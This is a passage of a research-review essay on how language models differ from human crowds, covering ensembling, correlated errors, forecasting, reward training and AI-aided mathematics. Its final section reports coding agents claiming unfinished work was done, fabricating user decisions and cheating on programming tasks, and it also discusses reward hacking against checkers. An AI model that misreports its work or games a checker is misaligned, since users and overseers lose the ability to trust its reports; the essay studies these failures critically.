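During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs mention the creatures, some of those outputs become fine-tuning examples, and the next model mentions the creatures more readily. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered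 the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

In *The Alien Mean*, the blogger marekkowal uses the title to mean a shared favourite that didn't come from people. Goblins are an easy example to notice because they look odd. A reward could equally promote a plausible phrase or a fashionable piece of advice, and users would have no reason to doubt that it was popular with people.

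### People who write with models

If millions of people take suggestions from a few models, their own work may become more alike. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review the evidence and argue that this is already happening. In one line of research, language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. Polishing made the texts more similar in complexity and less revealing of their writers' politics, personality, gender and age. For example, people who are more open to new experiences tend to use more long words, but polishing weakened that connection.

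Some of this loss could be welcome. Sourati and colleagues note that a more standard style may protect privacy and reduce prejudice against people who write in a non-standard dialect. But it can hide useful signs, such as the simplified and repetitive sentences that sometimes appear early in Alzheimer's disease. They also expect the effect to grow as people absorb the models' habits and later models learn from what those people write.

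Their article is an opinion piece that reviews other people's studies and reports no new data. The polishing results concern finished texts, which may look alike because the same program edited them all, even if their authors think differently. To show that people who use a model come to think more alike, researchers would need to test them while they work without it, ideally after months of use and in comparison with similar people who hadn't used one.

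Results for creative work are more mixed. Lin cites a study in which readers judged stories written with a model's help to be more creative, although the stories were more similar to one another. In a dataset of more than four million artworks, the average novelty of people's work fell once they used AI, but among those who explored many ideas and selected carefully, the most novel work became more novel. In a follow-up study of 31,076 creators, the total range of ideas grew because people produced more, even though each piece was less likely to be highly creative.

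## Whether many samples or many models make a crowd

If one answer from a model already sums up what a crowd would say, asking the model again should add little. If each answer is more like one person's guess, the median of many answers should be much more accurate than a single one. But a small gain could mean either that the first answer was already as good as a crowd's or only that the model keeps repeating itself.

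### Asking one model many times

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models to estimate how many marbles, sweets or coins fit in containers such as a measuring cup. Each model answered each of the 15 questions 30 times at temperature 1, reasoning in writing each time. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true number, so an error of 0.5 means an estimate was off by half the true number.

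| | One answer at temperature 0 | Most common of 30 | Mean of 30 | Median of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| People | – | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

For most of the weaker models, taking the median removed enormous errors. GPT-4's error hardly changed, and the difference could easily be chance. Its single answers were about as far off as answering "none" to every question, which would give an average error of exactly 1.

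The median was also the best method, or tied for best, for forecasting future quantities and Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. In both sets of questions, the median of five answers beat the most common answer among 30. But the election forecasts still leaned towards the Democrats after Chuang and colleagues took the median. The median helped less consistently in a further test on a German election.

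As in a human crowd, random errors such as a slip in multiplication tend to cancel across samples, but an error that every sample shares does not. Suppose a model has learned that a marble is 1 cm wide, when it is 1.6 cm. Its estimate of the number of marbles in a cup will then be about four times too high (1.6³ is 4.1), and so will the median of a thousand such estimates.

When a model replies with a single token, sampling once at a temperature near zero gives the same result as a vote among many samples. Voting can help more when the model reasons first, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

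Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. A question might ask, for example, how much coffee people drank at a conference. They scored errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high or too low is off by 1.

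For the typical model, errors shared by every sample accounted for 91% of the variance. Combining 30 samples therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the samples had been right on average on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. By the formula for correlated errors, 30 samples were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and more samples would hardly raise that number. In the Dutch casino contest, unlimited guesses from one person were worth about as much as two people's guesses.

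On each question, the samples shared an error, and their remaining errors were unrelated. Each sample was therefore a separate draw, as in a crowd, but the draws clustered around the same wrong number.

More varied answers didn't help. In a test of four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 made the spread of answers about four times as wide but changed the combined error by about 1% at most. Fortuna and Bertalanič also grouped samples in fives and had the models revise each answer twice, showing them the group's other answers. Disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error stayed almost the same, much as the Zürich students converged without improving their combined estimate. Answers revised without showing the models any others improved at least as much.

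These gains look much smaller than those of Chuang and colleagues partly because the studies measure error differently. Chuang and colleagues divide the error by the true number, so if a cup holds 100 marbles, a guess of 10,000 has an error of 99. Measured in powers of ten, the error is only 2. Removing a few absurd guesses therefore lowers Chuang and colleagues' measured error far more. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried the same container questions, 30 samples reduced the typical model's error by 2.1%, although OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved by 21.7%. Their models had at most 72 billion weights and ran with reasoning modes off, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

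### Asking different models

Different models may have learned different mistakes. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) showed photos of people, small objects and products to three models from different companies and asked for weights or prices. They took one answer from each model at a temperature of zero. The median of the three answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average, close to the 65% that an earlier large study found for human crowds.

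This result isn't guaranteed. The median of three answers is always one of the three, so if every model guesses too high, the median is only the second most accurate. It can be the most accurate when the models err in opposite directions, as they did for one photo, where two underestimated the person's weight and the third overestimated it.

For photos of people and objects, Talebirad and colleagues also sampled each of the three models 15 times at each of five temperatures. Combining these 225 answers per photo did not give a significantly better estimate than combining the three answers at temperature zero. Showing the models a product's title as well as its photo helped much more, reducing the average error in their price estimates from 88% to 45%.

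A mixed group may still do worse than its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič got 6.6% lower error by mixing five models of similar accuracy than by combining samples from each model separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated samples from the most accurate model.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a hard multiple-choice test, a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were similar in accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by about 2.7 points on average, though on a maths test the gain was smaller and could have been chance. A mixed group is therefore most useful when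 its members are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

### Forecasts and contamination

Forecasting allows a direct comparison with human crowds. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

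Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked 12 models 31 forecasting questions, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. The questions came from a tournament with 925 human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The models' median forecasts scored 0.20 and the people's scored 0.19, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

The study had so few questions that it could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the human crowd's lead over someone who always forecasts 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the group of models it belonged to, though this could be luck. The models shared a bias toward yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

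The models in that study made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Many researchers test models on past events instead, to avoid waiting. This risks contamination, where a model's training text includes the outcomes, so the model may be recalling them rather than predicting them.

Douven tested 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on events. Of these questions, 94 were decided after 1 September 2025, when every model's training data had already ended. Many of the other questions had outcomes that some models could have learned in training. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events from before their own training cutoff than on later ones.

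Contamination also changed which models looked best. On the original set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models scored 36% worse than that of ten models run by AI companies. On the 94 clean questions, it scored only 9% worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama rose from fourteenth to sixth.

The table shows how different ways of combining the 15 models' forecasts did on the clean questions.

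| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Learned weights | 0.241 |

Douven obtained the learned weights by fitting a logistic regression to 160 earlier questions. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost unrelated to weight (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the weights use differences between the models' errors, as a good method of combining a crowd's judgements should.

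The evidence for this is limited. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance. Always predicting 50% would also achieve most of the improvement from 0.313 to 0.241. A formula using only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku scored 0.243, but it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so part of its success comes from avoiding confident mistakes. Still, the learned weights captured some information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the weighted forecast rated the one that happened as more likely 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average.

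Human traders did far better than the models. On the 208 questions, the models' plain average scored 0.266, while market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132 (lower is better). Contamination should have helped the models in this comparison, so it can't explain the market's lead.

Douven argues that this doesn't contradict Schoenegger and colleagues' result, because the human crowds were different. Volunteers made the tournament forecasts shortly after each question opened, whereas traders choose which questions to bet on, react to one another's bets and keep updating as news arrives.

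### Models that fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

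The 33% baseline makes the models look unusually alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people may fall for them too. But errors shared for this reason still don't cancel out. They also make it risky to use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

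*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote count didn't show which one.

When every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). Choosing among their answers could therefore give the right one on at most 94.8% of these problems.

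The correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to calculate this limit. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and their errors are independent. All three are then wrong on 12.5% of questions. Now suppose instead that each question has four equally likely outcomes: only the first model is wrong, only the second is, only the third is, or all three are. Each model is still wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are still independent, but all three are wrong on 25% of questions. Chen found that the 67 models failed together more than twice as often as a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations.

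Seventeen problems is a small number, and Chen notes that automatic grading can penalize wordy answers. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for 2026 models on this test, so the grading may explain some of the shared failures. The format of the questions also matters, because when a large group of models chooses from a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. For every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same test, there were ten that no model got right.

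*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models averaged 0.77. The three together would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula.

That correlation overstates how similar the models' judgements are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people gave unrelated probabilities close to 50%, both would have errors near +0.5 when the event didn't happen and near −0.5 when it did, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. People were again much more accurate than the models. Without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned, the Metaculus community scored 0.100 and the best model 0.212.

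### Crowds of people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a mixed group could outperform either. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or altered. The altered headlines were real ones in which groups of people, such as men and women, had been swapped. People had judged the same headlines in an earlier study. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

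| Group | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%, so combining judgements added about six percentage points for people and four for models. The models gained less even though they started out more accurate, which fits the greater similarity of their errors. Abels and Lenaerts measured this similarity with Yule's Q:

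Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Here A and B are two members of a group, and each phrase stands for the number of headlines it describes. Q averaged 0.855 for models and 0.387 for people.

Q must be converted to an ordinary correlation before it can be used in the effective-number formula. If two models are each right 61% of the time, a Q of 0.855 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. For two people who are each right 55% of the time, a Q of 0.387 corresponds to about 0.20. As a rough guide, eight models are then worth about 1.6 independent ones, and eight people about 3.3. Using 0.855 without converting it would wrongly give 1.1 for the models.

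Adding people to strong models improved the simple average, but GPT-4o alone was right 72.1% of the time, more than any simple average in the table. The mixed groups outperformed GPT-4o only with learned weights. Learning those weights requires headlines with known answers and a record of how each member judged them, which nobody has for a new kind of question.

Simple averaging also strengthened a bias. Only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias on altered headlines, but the average across the models did, because averaging removed much of the random variation that hid a small tendency they shared.

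Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Simply averaging each model's initial forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Human forecasts therefore helped the models, but these comparisons don't show that the models improved on the human median.

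## How training for correct results moves models away from typical answers

A vote only measures how common each answer is. Training on checkable rewards instead reinforces answers that pass a test, so a model can learn to usually give an answer that few people give.

### Learning from attempts that pass

For each problem, the model writes a group of randomly sampled attempts, perhaps eight, and a checker gives each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

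advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 90% of human-written solutions to some kind of problem use a faulty method and 10% use a sound one. The table shows how often a model would use each method if its training succeeded perfectly.

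| Training and sampling | Faulty method | Sound method |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, temperature 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Imitation, temperature near zero | 100% | 0% |
| Checkable rewards | 0% | 100% |

The sound method can start out much rarer than this. In the formula for preference training given earlier, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that succeeded once in a thousand tries would succeed 96% of the time after training.

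However, the checker can reward only attempts that the model actually makes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that if every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

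The checker usually grades only the final result. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can therefore drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language without reducing the reward. It hypothesizes that this happens mainly when the task is new to the model.

### Search guided by a checker

A system can also use a checker to find unusual answers without changing the model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. The system keeps the best programs and puts some of them into the next prompt, and the model writes variations on them. Most variations are useless, but the system needs only a few good ones.

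FunSearch looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known had 496. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), edits longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. A model that returned only its most likely program would have been little use for either problem.

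Search and training both depend on a reliable checker, and the rarer correct attempts are, the more reliable the checker has to be. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the checker passes every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of the attempts that pass are wrong. Training on them would mostly teach the model to make mistakes that the checker misses, which is a form of reward hacking.

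### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

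pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of ten test problems on 5% of its tries. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of its tries and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on a single try, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 18 or more tries per problem. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell. On the 2024 AIME,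 the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

With so many tries, a model may get some answers right by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On an easier maths test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

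A small test from November 2026 is consistent with them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-weight model's single-try score by 2.1 points, but that the base model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 tries per problem.

Even if the training only makes existing successes more common, a low temperature may not have the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 AIME problems and a four-billion-weight model. Training on rewards had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tried to get the same gain from the base model with a sampling method that approximately raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. This method strongly favours responses that were already likely, but it did no better than always choosing the most likely token.

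They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the score rose to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised it to 13.2%. The base model could evidently write most of an answer itself, but the few tokens that raised the score were not its most likely ones. Training on rewards therefore doesn't work like a majority vote, even if all it does is bring out what the base model could already do.

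### Evidence for new ability

Cai and colleagues tried to help models solve problems on which their every attempt failed. In each of three rounds, they identified the problems a model couldn't solve in 256 tries, gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and then trained it on rewards. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training on rewards lowered it by 0.5 points.

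This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. They had also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model, and Cai and colleagues' use of 20 solutions is a small-scale example of that. Cai and colleagues' result of −0.5 points also supports the claim that ordinary training on rewards doesn't extend what a model can solve.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that training on rewards expanded the range of problems a model could solve, without a teacher. Applied directly to a model saved partway through pretraining, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that earlier studies saw no expansion because their models had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions. That can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' maths results, since they also started from base models without fine-tuning. And 32 tries may be too few to show the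 base model overtaking the trained one, which in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes happened only after hundreds of tries.

More detailed rewards can help a model learn to do something it almost never does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the final result failed, but rewarding each step towards it raised the rate to nearly 50%. By Yue and colleagues' measure, this isn't a new ability, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Rewarding each step also requires someone to know the right steps.

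Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect depends on what the base model can do beforehand. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- The model sometimes produces complete solutions, and training makes them common.
- The model can do each step but hardly ever puts the steps together. Training may teach it the combination, as when a model that has learned the functions f and g separately learns to compute f(g(x)).
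- The model lacks some of the steps and needs to learn them from examples first.

In Qu's experiments with small models, the second situation was difficult. Some models could do every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the checker to reward. A modest number of examples of combined steps was enough for training to start working.

On long tasks, the difference between the two views matters less, because making each step more reliable can in practice give the model a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 99% of the time. The model will succeed about once in 23,000 tries. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, it will succeed 37% of the time. With 10,000 steps, the base model's chance is less than one in 10⁴³, so no feasible number of tries would show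 that it could solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues' view implies that a trained model resembles the rare member of the crowd who succeeds. If a thousand people try a problem and one solves it, that person's answer will lose a vote, but a checker can find it and training can make it the model's usual answer. On this view, the crowd still limits the model, because training can't teach it anything from a problem that everyone fails. If the replies are right, training can also take a model past that limit, but both views imply that the trained model doesn't give the typical answer.

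The "crowd" in these experiments is a base model's own attempts, some of which may be solutions that no person ever wrote. So the results may go beyond what people have done even if training adds nothing to the base model.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

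Here too, the result depended on the checker. According to the Lean community, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains why one checker would not have been enough. During 2026, AI models had become good at finding bugs in checking programs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its reliability, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

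In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

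*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics tests. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025.

None of these is a typical human answer. Until November 2026, nearly everything people wrote about the Riemann hypothesis would have called it unproved, and no collection of text contained a proof to imitate. The results don't show how much training on checkable rewards contributed, because written reasoning, search and human guidance also played a part. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude over several months. It contrasts his work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

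### Hard and easy in different places

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that models and people differ in which tasks are relatively hard for them. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

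On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, the five passed 86% of families on average. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families. The five did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions, often the same variants that other models failed.

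Individual people answered the 136 original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On a single try, the best models therefore seem more accurate than an ordinary person even on these questions. People didn't take the sixteen-answer test, so the study can't show whether they are more consistent than the models.

People and models differ most clearly in which questions they get wrong. Kelly and colleagues compared accuracy on 19 kinds of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between people and models, meaning that models tended to do better on the kinds people did worse on. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did comparatively badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Only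 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, as models did with altered riddles.

Thinking for longer also helped more on some tasks than on others. When the team turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's sixteen-answer score fell by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People and models also answered partly different questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. But the five models used in development showed the same order on the full set of questions that people answered.

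People who assume that a model is like a person will often misjudge where it will fail. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan. Participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then predicted whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The nearly 19,000 responses covered 79 kinds of task. Participants predicted other people's answers quite well but were much worse at predicting models' answers.

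Someone who can invert a matrix can almost certainly add, so we reasonably infer the easier skill from the harder one. That inference depends on which abilities tend to occur together in people. If models had the abilities of an average person, or even of an expert, it should have worked about as well for them. When participants gave more weight to wrong answers, very large models such as GPT-4 did worse than simpler ones, because their good answers encouraged people to trust them on questions the models then got wrong.

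These models are now old, and the researchers suggest that people may get better at predicting models with practice. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they still have more to learn, since a model that can help prove a famous theorem may also make mistakes when counting mugs.

### Tasks without a checker

If training for correct answers pulls models away from typical answers, the crowd analogy should hold better for tasks where a program can't check the quality of the result, such as writing a eulogy or planning a city, than for writing code, which a program can test by running it. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes that such training works well in maths, where a program can compare answers by fixed rules, but is hard to extend to fields with open-form answers, such as finance.

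*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of this gap may come from measurement, because progress is hard to demonstrate, as well as to train for, without an agreed test. But the difference in training is a good reason to expect a real gap in performance. On open-ended tasks, models still depend heavily on imitating examples and on people's preferences, so what people commonly write and like influences their answers more.

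That makes the analogy more plausible for essays and advice than for proofs, but still not accurate. Preference training also moves models away from what people would say, as with the goblins. A model may also apply reasoning methods it learned from maths and programming to questions with no answer key. Its plan for a city may therefore combine conventional opinions with calculations that few people who hold those opinions would have made.

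## Why models take shortcuts in long tasks

Many companies now use agents for long jobs, such as reviewing a folder of documents or rewriting a program. An agent is a program in which a language model takes many steps and uses tools to open files, run code or search the web. Agents sometimes skip part of a job and report that the whole job is finished. A bored employee might do the same, so this behaviour seems to support the conduct claim, that a model trained on people's writing picks up their working habits.

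### Unfinished work reported as finished

Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case described to Fortune by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and told it to review each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full write-up and reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11.

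Skipping 69 files and hiding that it skipped them are separate failures. If the agent had stopped after 11 files and admitted it, the user could have told it to continue. They may also have different causes. A limit on how much text the model can handle might explain why it stopped, but wouldn't by itself explain why it claimed to have done all 80.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code, and in its summary the model described its work as an "additive approach". When the researcher asked whether it had made the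 conversion, it said it hadn't. The account draws on one person's experience, mostly with unusually hard jobs.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. These episodes, about 3,640 in total, came from at most 18% of the sessions. Because the method relied on developers' objections, it couldn't find false reports that the developers believed.

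Misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although developers objected less often overall. The growth wasn't statistically significant within code editors alone or command-line tools alone. Misreporting was more common in episodes from command-line tools (26.7%) than in those from editors (20.4%), and command-line sessions became more frequent, so part of the growth may reflect a change in how people use agents.

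A separate analysis of 8,600 coding sessions looked for severe overstatement, where an agent misled the user blatantly or persistently, or where the false report had serious consequences. It found this in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent recorded a specific user decision for each. Tang and colleagues drew some of their sessions from the same collection, and both analyses used a language model as judge, so their results aren't fully independent. Neither compared agents with people doing the same work.

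### The imitation argument

The argument that agents learned to do this from people has three premises:

1. People often take the easy route.
2. The text they write records this.
3. Models reproduce what is typical of that text.

If all three are true, we should expect models to take the easy route often.

How often people cut corners depends on the situation. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten die rolls and asked them to report the results. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% reported every roll honestly. Other participants had a simple program report for them and set its goal on a dial from accuracy to profit. Only about 15% chose full accuracy. To imitate people well, a model would have to learn which situations lead them to cut corners.

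The premise about text is the weakest, because published text mostly shows finished work. People rarely record the shortcuts they take, and they often have reasons to hide them. A cook, for example, may write out every step of a recipe but skip some at home. Exceptions include code comments that mark unfinished parts and forum posts by people who skipped the instructions.

Text does record how people report their work. "I've checked all the files" is an ordinary reply to a request to check some files, but reading the files may leave no text. A model could therefore learn what a report of finished work looks like without learning to do the work. The agent with the 80 files may have imitated a diligent employee's report rather than a lazy employee's habits. This plausibly explains part of the false report, but it doesn't explain why the agent stopped opening files.

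The premise about typical text fits base models better than deployed agents. Training on rewards can make a rare behaviour common, or the reverse. Models also differ greatly in how often they cut corners and how often they cooperate in games. We wouldn't expect this if they all imitated the same average person. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave several models the same opportunity to cheat on programming problems after they had seen another agent get away with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time and its GPT-5.6 Terra 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

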